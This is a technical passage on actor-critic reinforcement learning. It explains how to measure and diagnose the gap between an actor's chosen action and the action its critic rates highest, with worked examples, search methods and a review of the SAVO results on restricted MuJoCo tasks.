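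Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) showed in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* that counting the states where a policy agrees with the optimal one can be badly misleading. Their task was a chain of 200 states with two actions, a reward of 1 in a few states near one end and a reward of 0.1 in a few near the other. They considered only policies that take one action up to some point in the chain and the other action beyond it, and the optimal policy isn't of this form. The policy that agreed with the optimal one in the most states performed poorly, even when it was chosen using the exact optimal Q-function, because it agreed across a large region where the choice of action hardly mattered and disagreed in a smaller region where it mattered a lot. Weighting each disagreement by its greedy gap, the difference in value between the two actions, led to the best performance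 possible with policies of this form.

Agreement is also sensitive to small errors in the critic. Farahmand and colleagues note that when there are two actions, the greedy action is sure to be correct if the error in each action's value is less than half the difference between the two values. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, for an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. In a typical state, errors of just over 0.02, or 0.14% of the state value, could therefore change which action is greedy.

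The *rank* of the actor's action is the share of candidate actions that it outscores. It depends heavily on where the candidates come from, and in high-dimensional action spaces a top rank among random candidates is easy to achieve. Suppose the critic's value for six joint torques is minus the squared distance from the greedy action, which lies in the middle of the allowed range of −1 to 1. An actor that is off by 0.2 on every joint outscores 99.9% of uniformly random actions. Its value is still 0.24 below the greedy action's, which is 12% of the average shortfall of 2 for a random action.

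Measuring the *distance* between the actor's action and the greedy one requires no critic values once the greedy action is known, but distance can overstate or understate the difference in value. If a robot is already falling, torques of −0.9 and 0.9 might have values of 5.00 and 4.99. The actions are 1.8 apart, almost the whole range, but their values differ by only 0.01. When a robot inserts a peg into a tight hole, a movement of 0.50 might have a value of 5 and a movement of 0.52 a value of only 1. These actions are 0.02 apart, but their values differ by 4.

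Schaul and colleagues say the first kind of situation is one reason agents can keep changing their greedy actions without losing performance. Jain and colleagues expect the second kind in precise manipulation. TD3's critic may understate such sharp drops in value. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* explains that TD3 adds noise to the next action in the critic's training targets, which makes the critic assign similar values to nearby actions. Jain and colleagues removed this noise from their own algorithm because it might hide important differences.

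For a stochastic actor, the tester can also compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its distribution to the soft-greedy one. In the four-action example at τ = 0.1, the divergence is 0.63 for an actor that always takes the best action and 0.24 for one that chooses uniformly at random. The random actor is closer to the soft-greedy policy, although its average greedy gap is 0.1 and the other actor's is zero. Multiplying the divergence by τ gives each actor's shortfall on SAC's objective, which is 0.063 for the actor that always takes the best action and 0.024 for the random one. The divergence is therefore a good measure of how well training has optimised a SAC actor, but not of how often the actor takes the best action.

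### Normalising the gap

A gap of 0.05 means little without a scale. The size of the critic's values is a poor scale because it can make an agent that never takes the best action look almost perfectly greedy. In Seaquest, an agent that always took the second-best action would lose only about 0.3% of the state value per choice by the critic's estimate. Marino and colleagues estimated their agents' amortization gaps in 100 states and report that they were small relative to the objective. That comparison alone doesn't show that the actors were close to the best available choice. Their separate finding that the gaps had a negligible effect on performance in evaluation is more informative.

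A better scale is how much the choice of action matters in that state. One version divides the actor's gap by the average gap of a uniformly random action:

G_norm(s) = [max_a Q(s,a) − Q(s,π(s))] / [max_a Q(s,a) − average_a Q(s,a)]

The result is 0 for a greedy actor and 1 for an actor that does no better than random choice. In the four-action example, the denominator is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the soft-greedy policy at τ = 0.1 has a normalised gap of 0.54. Adding 15 to all four values would not change this gap.

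Dividing by the full range from the best to the worst action is riskier, because one disastrous action can make all the others look equally good. Any version becomes unstable in states where the values are almost equal, because it divides one tiny number by another. Summing the gaps and the spreads over all tested states before dividing avoids this, because states where the choice hardly matters then have little influence.

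Normalisation removes the effect of adding a constant to the critic's values or multiplying them by a positive number, but not the effect of other rescalings. Lin, Shan and colleagues point out that applying any strictly increasing function to the critic's values doesn't change which action in a set of candidates is best. It also preserves every action's rank.

| Measure | Add a constant to Q | Multiply Q by 10 | Take the logarithm of Q |
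|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy gap | same | 10 times larger | changes |
| Normalised gap | same | same | changes |
| Agreement rate, rank, distance | same | same | same |
| Divergence from soft-greedy (τ fixed) | same | changes | changes |

The scale used to measure the gap matters for contrastive critics, whose ideal score is the logarithm of how many times as likely as average the goal is. Suppose the best action in one state makes the goal 4 times as likely as average and the actor's action makes it 2 times as likely. In another state, the figures are 0.04 and 0.02. The gap in the critic's score is log 2, or 0.69, in both states. Without the logarithm, the gap is 2 in the first state and 0.02 in the second. Neither scale is wrong, but which one is used affects where the actor's choices look worst.

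The scores may not be literal logarithms either. Bastankhah and colleagues scale all embeddings to length 1, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. If these scores were logarithms, no action could be more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as another to reach the goal. The order of the actions may still be right, so rank is the safer measure when comparing different kinds of critics.

### Which states to test

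Testing on states from the training buffer measures how well the actor has learned the problem it was trained on, including situations that only earlier, less skilled versions of the agent got into. Testing on states from the agent's own runs shows how it behaves now, but leaves out situations it has learned to avoid. To predict what the agent will do somewhere new, the tester has to create altered situations, for example by pushing the robot or moving an obstacle. For a goal-reaching agent, the tester must also choose goals, including unfamiliar pairings of state and goal.

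The theory of Farahmand and colleagues shows why the choice of which states to sample matters. Their bound on lost performance multiplies the average gap by a factor that depends on how much more often the relevant policies visit a state than the sample includes it. If those policies reach states missing from the sample, the factor is infinite, and a small average gap doesn't guarantee a small loss in performance. They call the best choice of sampling distribution an open question.

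Even in a well-chosen sample, the average can hide large gaps. If the gap is 0.001 in 990 states and 5 in the other 10, the average is about 0.05 and the median is 0.001. The large gaps show up only in the highest percentiles.

A small sample may miss the problem. If a situation makes up 1% of states, 100 independent draws will miss it 37% of the time. If it makes up 0.1%, they will miss it 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Consecutive states from one run resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent draws. Yet a situation that makes up 0.1% of states comes up, on average, once in every run of 1,000 steps, and one bad action may be enough to make the robot fall.

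### What a test report should contain

Recording these choices lets another researcher repeat the test or see why a different test gave a different result. The example entries are for a TD3 agent that controls the Half-Cheetah.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Networks | Actor and critics from the same checkpoint, at three points in each of five training runs |
| Value estimate | Current critic 1, with the lower of the two critics as a second result |
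| Rule | Hard maximum over all allowed torques (a soft-greedy test would give τ, and a data-like one the source and number of candidates) |
| Actor's action | The actor's output without exploration noise |
| Search for the maximum | The method, and the number of critic evaluations per state |
| Measure | Greedy gap, raw and normalised by the gap of a random action |
| States | 3,000 each from the buffer, from the agent's own runs, and from runs with random pushes |
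| Summary | Mean, median, 95th and 99th percentiles and maximum for each set of states, with a description of the worst cases |

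## Finding the action the critic rates highest

When a tester can't try every action, the measured greedy gap is only a lower bound on the true gap, so a weak search makes an actor look greedier than it is. Finding one action that the critic rates above the actor's choice proves that the actor isn't greedy in that state. Proving that it is greedy requires an upper bound on the critic's values for all untried actions, which most search methods don't provide.

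### A critic with two peaks

Suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1, and in some state the critic's value is the larger of two curves:

Q(a) = max{ 0.6 − 4(a + 0.5)², 1 − 4(a − 0.8)² }

The critic has a peak of 0.6 at a = −0.5 and a higher peak of 1 at a = 0.8, with a valley of about −0.9 near a = 0.11. An actor that starts at a = 0 climbs to the lower peak and stops there, leaving a greedy gap of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

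Critics for real robots can have several peaks too. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, trained robot arms to pick up objects. They point out that a critic for this task may give high values to movements towards objects and low values to movements into the gaps between them.

### Grids and random samples

A grid search evaluates evenly spaced actions. In the example, the best value on a five-point grid (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) is 0.84 at a = 1, so the measured gap is 0.24. On a nine-point grid, the gap is 0.39. A grid needs too many points when there are many joints, as with the seven-joint arm that Lillicrap and colleagues considered.

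Uniform random sampling works well in one dimension. The critic rates actions between about 0.48 and 1 above the actor's action. This region covers 26% of the range, so the chance that sixteen draws all miss it is less than 1%.

When actions have more dimensions, a random action can be much less likely to beat the actor's. Suppose an action consists of six torques, one per joint, and the critic's value is the lowest of six such curves, one for each torque. A task where one badly placed finger is enough to drop the object could work this way. An actor that chooses −0.5 for every joint gets a value of 0.6, and the maximum is still 1. A random action beats the actor's only if all six torques land on the better peak, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. A tester would need about 15,600 draws for a 99% chance of finding a better action in a given state.

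Sampling around the actor's output seems to take less compute but has a worse flaw. It can only show whether the actor has reached the nearest local maximum of the critic's values. If the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1 around −0.5, the nearest better action is almost ten standard deviations away. In practice, every sample will score below 0.6, and the tester will report a gap of zero no matter how many samples they take. Jain and colleagues found that in high-dimensional action spaces, random variation around the actor's output doesn't produce much better actions.

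### Gradient ascent from many starts

Gradient ascent computes the critic's slope at the current action, moves the action a small step uphill, clips it to the allowed range and repeats. The update before clipping is a ← a + η · ∂Q/∂a, where η is the step size. At η = 0.05, each step in the example removes 40% of the remaining distance to the peak, and ten steps from a = 0.2 end within 0.004 of 0.8. At η = 0.25, the action jumps back and forth across the peak without converging. A tester should therefore keep the action the critic rated highest during the search, not the last one.

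The starting point determines which peak the climb reaches. A climb from the actor's own output stays there, because the slope is already zero. Any start above 0.11 leads to the better peak, so a random start succeeds 44% of the time, and the chance that eight random starts all fail is below 1%. In the six-joint version, all six torques must start above 0.11, which happens in 0.8% of random starts. A 99% chance of reaching the highest peak therefore requires about 600 starts. At 20 steps each, these climbs take at least as much computation as the 15,600 random draws, but they end much closer to the top.

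Some recent agents run a search like this every time they act. The agent in *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) draws 32 candidate actions from its actor and moves each by two gradient steps of length 0.01. It then scores each candidate by the lowest of four critics' estimates and takes the one with the highest score. Choosing an action this way takes 1.59 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 1.11 for the actor alone. The two steps move a candidate by at most 0.02, so they can refine an action but can't carry it across a wide valley. Whether the search reaches another peak depends on how widely the actor spreads its 32 samples.

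*Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) uses gradient ascent to probe a learned model of the simulator. The search starts from the trained policy's action, adjusts it to increase the model's predicted return, and keeps the best action found along the way, including the policy's own. Any test of greediness should also include the actor's action among the candidates, so that the gap between the highest value found and the value of the actor's action can't be negative. Because this search has only one starting point, it can't rule out a better action elsewhere.

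### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) searches without using slopes:

1. Draw a batch of actions from a wide distribution.
2. Rank them by critic value and keep the best few.
3. Fit a bell curve to the ones kept.
4. Draw the next batch from that curve, and repeat.

Kalashnikov and colleagues search for the highest-rated action with the cross-entropy method (CEM). They sample 64 candidate actions per round, keep the best 6 and run two rounds, for a total of 128 critic evaluations per decision. Their agent has no actor network, so this search determines how close its chosen action comes to the one the critic rates highest. They describe CEM as "moderately robust to local optima for low-dimensional problems", and their actions have eight components.

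CEM works well on the two-peak critic. If the first batch is drawn uniformly, the best 6 of 64 actions typically all lie within about 0.1 of the better peak, so the second batch concentrates there.

The search can fail when the better peak is narrow. Suppose the second curve is 1 − 400(a − 0.8)², which has the same height but a tenth of the width. Only about 2 of the 64 actions in the first batch now score above 0.6, so the other four of the best six lie near −0.5. The bell curve fitted to these six is centred at about −0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. The second batch contains about one action on the narrow peak, and the third probably contains none. The search then settles at −0.5, even though its first batch included better actions.

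*A Simple Decentralized Cross-Entropy Method* (2022) reports this failure on a function with eight local peaks, where CEM moved to a lower peak after sampling the highest one. Running several independent copies of the search, each with its own bell curve, avoided the problem. *Bregman Centroid Guided Cross-Entropy Method* (2025) says ordinary CEM often collapses this way. *GACEM* (2020) tests a variant that fits one bell curve to the best samples in a buffer, and finds it more likely than ordinary CEM to get stuck between two peaks. A tester can avoid part of the loss by recording the highest-rated action from any round instead of the centre of the final bell curve.

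The first distribution also has to be wide, because if CEM starts from a narrow curve around the actor's output, it fails for the same reason as local sampling. In *Actor-Expert*, Lim, Joseph and colleagues (2018) describe the usual choice as a bell curve with a large variance. They also suggest taking a few gradient ascent steps from each sample before ranking, which combines the two methods.

### Exact maximisation

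*CAQL* (Ryu, Chow and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find the true maximum when the critic consists of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). With every unit fixed as on or off, the critic is a linear function of the action and easy to maximise. The method therefore searches over the on/off settings and the action together, using a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

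Take a unit whose input y can range from −2 to 3. Write z for its output and let ζ be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Four linear constraints describe the unit exactly:

z ≥ y,  z ≥ 0,  z ≤ y + 2(1 − ζ),  z ≤ 3ζ

If ζ = 1, the first and third constraints force z to equal y. If ζ = 0, the second and fourth force z to be zero. These constraints, linked from layer to layer, describe the whole critic.

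A critic with layers of 32 and 16 units has 2⁴⁸ on/off patterns, or about 280 trillion. Solvers avoid trying them all by ruling out large groups at once. For the two-peak critic, for example, a solver can split the range of actions at 0. To the left of 0, the first curve never exceeds 0.6 and the second never exceeds −1.56, so the critic rates no action there above 0.6. To the right, neither curve exceeds 1. If the search has already found the value 1 at a = 0.8, no other action can beat it, so the maximum is exactly 1 and the gap exactly 0.4.

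Ryu and colleagues timed the methods on critics of this size. Gradient ascent took about 0.1 milliseconds per state, CEM 0.3 to 0.6, and exact maximisation 70 to 260. The exact method is too slow for many robots to use while acting, but even at 260 milliseconds per state, a test of 3,000 states takes only 13 minutes. Its worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of units, however, and Ryu and colleagues used gradient ascent for critics with layers of 400 and 300 units. A solver that runs out of time can still return the best action found and an upper bound on the maximum.

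An upper bound takes less computation if the description of each unit is loosened, a step known as *convex relaxation*. For the unit above, the relaxed version allows any output between the true one and the line 0.6(y + 2), so at y = 0 the output may be anything from 0 to 1.2. The relaxed maximum is never lower than the true one, because the true critic is one of the possibilities allowed. If the bound for the two-peak critic were 1.3 and a search had found an action rated 1, an actor choosing −0.5, which the critic rates 0.6, would have a true gap between 0.4 and 0.7. If the bound were 1.05 and the actor chose 0.8, which the critic rates 1, its gap would be at most 0.05.

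The exact method also works for the lower of two critics' values, as used in SAC, if the program maximises a number t that may not exceed either value. For a contrastive critic with a fixed goal, ψ(g) is constant, so the score is linear in φ(s,a) and the method applies if φ is a ReLU network. It doesn't apply directly if the agent scales its embeddings to length 1, as Bastankhah and colleagues do, because that scaling isn't linear.

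| Method | Typical failure | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Too many points in high dimensions | Lower bound on the gap (also an upper bound if the critic's maximum slope is known) |
| Uniform sampling | Misses peaks that need several dimensions to be right at once | Lower bound |
| Sampling around the actor | Misses every distant peak | Lower bound, often zero |
| Gradient ascent from many starts | No start is on the slope of the highest peak | Lower bound |
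| CEM | Settles on a broad, lower peak | Lower bound |
| Convex relaxation | The bound is too loose to be useful | Upper bound |
| Exact maximisation | Takes too long on large critics | The gap itself, within the solver's tolerance |

### Checking the search

When exact maximisation is too slow, the tester can check the search by adding an artificial peak to the critic at a random action in each state. Each peak is higher than any value already found in that state, and the tester counts how often the search finds it. If the search finds all of 200 planted peaks, its miss rate for peaks of that kind is probably below 1.5%. The planted peaks should be about as narrow as the real ones the tester worries about missing, because wide peaks are easy to find.

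Some candidate actions should lie at the limits of the action range. Sixteen uniform draws miss a peak shaped like the better one in the example 0.2% of the time if it lies in the middle of the range, but 6% of the time if it lies at the edge, where half of it is cut off. With six joints, a single draw is 64 times less likely to hit a peak in a corner than one in the middle. Such peaks may be common, since in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, the actions that Q3C's critic generated as possible maxima often clustered near the limits. Adding the 64 corners of a six-joint range to the candidates takes little computation. Q3C's critics are also useful for checking a search, since their true maximum is known by construction.

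Another check is to see whether two methods agree, but this works only if they would fail in different ways. In the two-peak example, local sampling, gradient ascent from the actor's output and CEM with a narrow start all wrongly report a gap of zero. Agreement between gradient ascent from random starts and CEM with a wide start is better evidence.

The tester can also increase the search budget until the measured gap stops growing. For uniform sampling in the two-peak example, with the actor's action always among the candidates, the average result is:

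| Draws per state | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured gap | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.398 | 0.400 |

The curve levels off at the true gap of 0.4. But a curve can also be flat because the budget is too small. In the six-joint version, a search with 100 draws finds nothing better than the actor's action in 97% of states, so the curve for most individual states would stay at zero. The search finds a better action in 26% of states with 1,000 draws and in 95% with 10,000. Increasing the budget by factors of ten and plotting the average over many states makes a slow rise easier to see.

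### Maxima far from the data

A search that passes these checks finds the action the critic rates highest, but the rating may be wrong. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of 0.5 and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.75, or about 0.89 with 10,000 actions. Real critics make similar errors for similar actions, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but a more thorough search still tends to find larger ones.

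The risk is greatest for actions unlike any in the training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RetraQ*, illustrate why with two critics for an action that has two components, u and v:

Q₁ = u + 0.75v  and  Q₂ = u − 0.75v

If every action in the data has v = 0, the two critics agree on all of them, and we can't tell from the data which is right. But if u and v can each range from −1 to 1, Q₁ is highest at u = 1, v = 1 and Q₂ is highest at u = 1, v = −1. An actor that chooses u = 1, v = 0 then has a greedy gap of 0.75 under either critic, but no gap if its choice is compared only with actions that have v = 0, like those in the data.

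They also measured the effect in an artificial problem with 16 action dimensions, where they could compute the true value of every action. Plain gradient ascent on the critic reached actions with a predicted value of 1.50 and a true value of −16.8. Their method, which uses a network trained to imitate the data, removes most of the part of each gradient step that points away from the data, then moves the resulting action back towards the data. With that final correction, predicted and true values differed by at most 0.07.

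Accurate maximisation during training can lower an agent's return. On the Humanoid task with the wider action range, agents trained by Ryu and colleagues averaged a return of 460 with exact maximisation and 623 with gradient ascent. Ryu and colleagues suspect that their small critic was too inaccurate for its true maximum to be a useful target.

One way to keep the search near the data is to choose among actions generated by an imitation network, as Lin, Shan and colleagues do. Another is to subtract a penalty that grows with distance from the data. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) use such a penalty in a controller for starting up a chemical reactor and for switching a paper machine between grades. At each step, the controller maximises the critic's value minus two penalties, one for leaving the region covered by past operations and one for changing the controls too fast.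 A greedy-gap test should leave out the second penalty unless the actor's own objective includes it.

Some actors build an action by gradually removing noise. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one existing method computes the critic's slope at actions that are still noisy, although the critic has trained only on finished ones. A greedy-gap test of these actors should apply the critic only to finished actions.

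Whatever the constraint, the report should show the constrained and unconstrained maxima side by side. Suppose that in states like the one in the two-peak example, the data contain only actions between −0.8 and 0:

| Actions searched | Best action | Critic value | Gap of an actor at −0.5 | Distance of the best action from the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the data's range | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
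| Up to 0.5 outside it | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| All allowed actions | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

The last row shows that the actor doesn't choose the action its critic rates highest, and the first shows that the actor has found the best of the actions for which the critic has direct evidence. If the agent has two or more critics, the tester should also report how much their values differ for each of the best actions. A large difference suggests that the high value is an error, but a small one doesn't rule that out, because critics trained on the same data can have the same error. The tester has to try the action to find out whether it earns more.

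## Tracing a gap to its cause

A search can show that the critic rates another action above the actor's, but not why the actor didn't choose it. The actor may have settled on a lower local maximum of the critic's values, or its network may compromise between states instead of fitting the best action in each. It may not have caught up with recent changes in the critic, its loss may favour something other than the greedy action, or the state may be unlike any in its training. These causes need different remedies: a larger actor network can reduce the compromise between states, for example, but it can't remove a local maximum from the critic's values.

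### Splitting the gap in two

The tester starts at the actor's action and climbs by gradient ascent, with steps small enough not to jump across a valley. The climb ends at the top of the hill on which the actor's action lies. If Q_top is the critic's value there and Q_max is the highest value that a wide search finds, the gap has two parts:

G(s) = [Q_top − Q(s,π(s))] + [Q_max − Q_top]

The *local part*, in the first bracket, is the value the actor loses by not reaching the top of its own hill. The *distant part* is the value it loses because a higher peak lies elsewhere. Suppose the actor chooses −0.3 under the two-peak critic of the previous section. That action has a value of 0.44, the top of its hill has a value of 0.6, and the better peak has a value of 1. The gap of 0.56 therefore consists of a local part of 0.16 and a distant part of 0.40.

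### Stuck on a lower peak

When an actor is at a local optimum, the local part of its gap is almost zero and the distant part is large. The critic's slope at its action, the action-gradient ∂Q/∂a, is also close to zero. How small the slope must be depends on the shape of the hill. At a slope of 0.01, an actor could gain only about 0.000006 by climbing to the top of a hill as steep as those in the two-peak example, but it could gain 0.02 on a straight ramp across the whole range from −1 to 1. The local part is already in units of value, so it is a better guide than a fixed threshold for the gradient.

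If the actor's action is at the limit of the allowed range and the critic's values keep rising beyond it, the slope is large even though no allowed step would help. The tester should therefore set to zero any component of the gradient that points out of the range. A zero slope can mean that the action is at a peak or on a plateau, where all nearby actions have the same value. The tester can distinguish these by sampling a few nearby actions, which score lower around a peak and the same on a plateau.

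To confirm the diagnosis, the tester trains a copy of the actor to imitate the best actions from the search, then trains it on the original loss with the critic frozen. If the copy keeps choosing those actions, the network can represent them and the loss favours them, so the problem was the original actor's starting point. If the copy stops choosing them, training on other states is changing its actions.

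*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* makes the same distinction between policies an actor can't represent and policies its training fails to find.

That 2026 paper studies an actor-critic agent that can't observe the full state of its task, and computes the exact performance of the best policy in the agent's policy class. Training settled on a policy that performed 35% worse than that optimum on the task's objective, which is separate from the critic's values. This learning failure hurt performance more than the limits of the policy class did. The paper traces the failure to biased estimates during learning. A greedy-gap test can't detect this bias because it takes the critic's estimates as given.

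### Compromise between states

An actor that compromises has a local part above zero. The critic's slope at its action isn't zero, but training no longer moves the action. For each state, the tester computes the parameter gradient, which is the change in the actor's weights that would raise the critic's value there fastest. Under compromise, these gradients are individually large but cancel when averaged. The tester can measure this cancellation by dividing the length of the average gradient by the average length of the gradients.

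In the earlier two-state example with weights 0.9 and 0.1, this ratio is 0.8 at the start of training, when the shared action is 0. It falls to 0 when the action reaches the best compromise, which is 0.8. In a real test the ratio won't reach zero, because a finite sample of states never balances perfectly. With 3,000 independent states, sampling noise alone gives a ratio of about 1/√3000, or 0.018.

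A saturated output can look similar to compromise. Many actors, including those of Marino and colleagues, pass their output through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1. At an output of 0.999, the slope of tanh is only 0.002, so even a strong action-gradient hardly changes the weights. Each state's parameter gradient is therefore small under saturation, whereas under compromise the individual gradients are large but cancel.

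To isolate the effect of compromise between states, the tester freezes the critic and trains a copy of the actor on the affected state alone. The copy doesn't have to fit any other states, so it reaches the nearby local maximum of the critic's value estimate, which closes the local part of the gap. Training a wider actor on all the states then shows whether more capacity would help. If the critic receives information that the actor lacks, widening the actor won't remove the conflict between states.

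### Lagging behind the critic

A lagging actor also has a non-zero slope at its action, but its average parameter gradient is not zero, so it is still moving. To test for lag, one can freeze the critic and keep training a copy of the actor on the same states with the same loss. If the gap closes, the actor was lagging. In the earlier example of a lagging actor, the gap would shrink by 19% per update with the critic frozen, leaving 1.5% of it after 20 updates.

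The copy needs enough updates for rare states to catch up. In the two-state example with a separate action for each state, the gap in the rare state takes about 114 updates to fall to 0.01, so a tester who stopped after 20 would mistake slow learning for compromise. Training should continue until the average parameter gradient is no larger than sampling noise.

A second copy of the agent, whose critic keeps training for the same number of updates, makes the result easier to interpret. If the gap closes only with the frozen critic, the actor was lagging because the critic kept changing. If it closes in both copies, the agent hadn't finished training.

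### A loss that favours something else

The tester compares a SAC actor with the best distribution for the entropy-regularised objective instead of the single best action. If the actor matches that distribution, the objective accounts for the whole gap. Scoring the actor's mean action is a quick first check because it leaves out the randomness that the objective rewards.

The comparison must use the temperature in the actor's loss, which may differ from the critic's. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) analyses agents with separate temperatures for the two networks, and a version with no entropy bonus for the actor. Suppose the critic's value is −(a − 1)², its training used a temperature of 0.2, and the actor's loss uses 0.05. The intended gap is half the actor's temperature, or 0.025. If the measured gap is 0.1, then 0.075 still needs an explanation. Using the critic's temperature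 by mistake would give an intended gap of 0.1 and appear to explain the whole gap.

If the actor's objective includes an imitation term or another penalty, the tester searches for the action that scores best on the whole objective. The critic's slope at the actor's choice need not be zero, because the penalty's slope can balance it.

### States missing from training

Poor generalisation produces a small gap on training states and a larger one on new states. The comparison should use normalised gaps, since the raw gap could also be larger because the choice of action matters more in the new states.

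The control works because the actor's loss needs only states, not rewards or outcomes. The tester freezes the critic, adds half of the new states to the actor's training batches and measures the gap on both halves. If the gap closes on the added half, the actor could have handled those states but had never trained on them. If it also closes on the other half, the training carries over to similar states. If the gap remains on the added half, it has another cause, such as the actor having settled on a lower peak in the critic's value estimates.

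### Putting the tests together

| Cause | Signature | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower peak | Action-gradient near zero, better action elsewhere | Move a copy of the actor to the better action and resume training with the critic frozen: it stays there |
| Compromise | Action-gradients not zero, average parameter gradient near zero | Train a copy on the affected state alone: the local part disappears |
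| Lag | Average parameter gradient not zero | Freeze the critic and continue training on all states: the gap closes |
| Intended softness or penalty | Gap relative to the greedy action, none relative to the full objective | Compare the actor with the best solution of its own loss |
| Poor generalisation | Gap mainly on unseen states | Add unseen states to the actor's training: the gap closes on them |

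Several causes can contribute to the same gap. Suppose a TD3 agent has an average gap of 0.50 on training states. Training a copy of the actor against the frozen critic lowers the gap to 0.38, so lag accounts for 0.12. Adjusting the copy's action in small steps that raise the critic's value estimate, separately for each state, lowers the gap to 0.30, so compromise between states accounts for 0.08. The remaining 0.30 comes from higher peaks elsewhere in the critic's estimates. The split is approximate because further training can move the actor toward a different peak.

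The intended part of the gap should be identified first, since it needs no remedy. Training against the frozen critic should come next, before the test for compromise. That test trains on a single state, which removes lag as well as compromise, so used alone it would leave unclear which of them caused the gap.

### Actors stuck on restricted tasks

Jain and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of actors stuck on lower peaks. They measure suboptimality by the greedy gap. (The printed formula uses "arg max", which gives an action, but it should use "max", which gives a value.) To create tasks where they expected a large gap, they restricted the actions of robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to compare algorithms.

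In the restricted tasks, an action works only if it lies inside one of several randomly placed balls in the space of actions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot with three torques, and Walker, a two-legged robot with six, the simulator replaces any invalid action with zero torque for 0.008 seconds. In two tasks where a cart balances a pendulum, the simulator responds to an invalid action by pushing the cart left, because doing nothing is often the best action when the pendulum is upright. Jain and colleagues adjusted the balls so that enough valid actions remained to solve each task.

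All invalid actions have the same effect in a given state, so the true Q-function is flat across them. Its values can be higher in the valid regions, forming separate peaks. In the restricted single-pendulum task, where an action is one number, Jain and colleagues plotted the final critic's values and marked the action a trained TD3 actor chose. That action was at a local peak, and the critic's values had a higher peak elsewhere.

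Their remedy, SAVO (successive actors for value optimization), trains additional actors and takes whichever proposed action the critic rates highest. Each additional actor climbs a modified version of the critic, which replaces all values below the best one found so far with that value:

Ψᵢ(s,a) = max{ Q(s,a), Q(s,a₀), …, Q(s,aᵢ₋₁) }

Here a₀ to aᵢ₋₁ are the earlier actors' proposals. In the two-peak example, if the original actor proposes −0.5, the modified critic is flat at 0.6 everywhere except between about 0.48 and 1, where the better peak rises above that value. This removes the lower peak, but an actor on the flat part has no slope to follow. SAVO therefore trains another network to approximate the modified critic smoothly, which can give the actor a slope towards the remaining peak.

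Adding candidates can't lower the critic's value of the chosen action, but the candidates may still not include the greedy action. The main text states that policy iteration with this rule converges to the optimal policy in small, finite problems, but the appendix proves only that it converges to a final policy, which may be locally rather than globally optimal.

Jain and colleagues compared SAVO with six alternatives, using ten random seeds (independent training runs) per task. The alternatives were:

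- TD3 with its usual single actor
- TD3 with extra actions sampled around the actor's output
- an ensemble of actors
- a cross-entropy search
- Greedy Actor-Critic, which trains its actor towards the best of the actions that a more random policy proposes
- a version of Greedy Actor-Critic built on TD3

SAVO had the best overall results across seven tasks, which included restricted locomotion, a mining game and recommender systems. It also learned faster than TD3 on tasks with a simulated robot hand.

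These comparisons involve whole training runs, in which a better actor also changes the data and the critic. Jain and colleagues also trained a SAVO agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed the additional actors without changing the critic. The return dropped sharply, so the original actor was evidently not choosing the critic's best actions by itself.

That test shows that the gap mattered, but not what caused it. Additional actors would also help if the original one were lagging behind the critic or compromising. The critic had learned to predict returns for all three actors acting together, so its values were no longer exact for the actor that remained. The plots of the critic's values and the contrast with unrestricted tasks are stronger evidence for local optima. Training the remaining actor further against the frozen critic would have shown whether it was stuck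 at a local optimum or only lagging.

The benefit of more actors levels off. A table of costs and returns on MuJoCo lists three configurations in order of size:

| Configuration | Return | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1,108 | 0.062 s | 619 MB |
| Middle | 2,927 | 0.088 s | 640 MB |
| Largest | 3,517 | 0.122 s | 681 MB |

The first increase in size multiplies the return by 2.6, and the second multiplies it by only 1.2. Going from the smallest configuration to the largest roughly doubles the time and increases memory use by 10%.

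### Controls on the restricted-task result

On the unrestricted versions of the locomotion tasks, TD3, which has a single actor, performed about as well as SAVO, as did most of the other methods. Poor tuning is therefore an unlikely explanation for their failures on the restricted versions. Plots of the critic's values for unrestricted Hopper show a clear path to a broad region of good actions, while those for restricted Hopper show many separate peaks. The plots compress three action dimensions into two, which can distort distances. Jain and colleagues consider such plots inconclusive for robots with six or more action dimensions.

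Choosing actions randomly did not solve the problem. SAC did better than TD3 on some restricted tasks and worse on others, including Hopper and the double pendulum. A summary in the main text ranks SAC above TD3 without mentioning the tasks where it did worse. In a preliminary test on the restricted double pendulum, combining SAC with SAVO clearly improved on SAC alone, which suggests SAC's actor had also been stuck.

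Resetting the networks didn't help either. Agents sometimes keep habits from early training, and a reset can break them. Jain and colleagues tried this with TD3 in the mining game, resetting either the whole network or its last layer every 200,000, 500,000 or 1 million iterations. None of the six versions beat ordinary TD3. A reset gives the actor a new starting point but leaves the peaks in place, so the actor can get stuck again.

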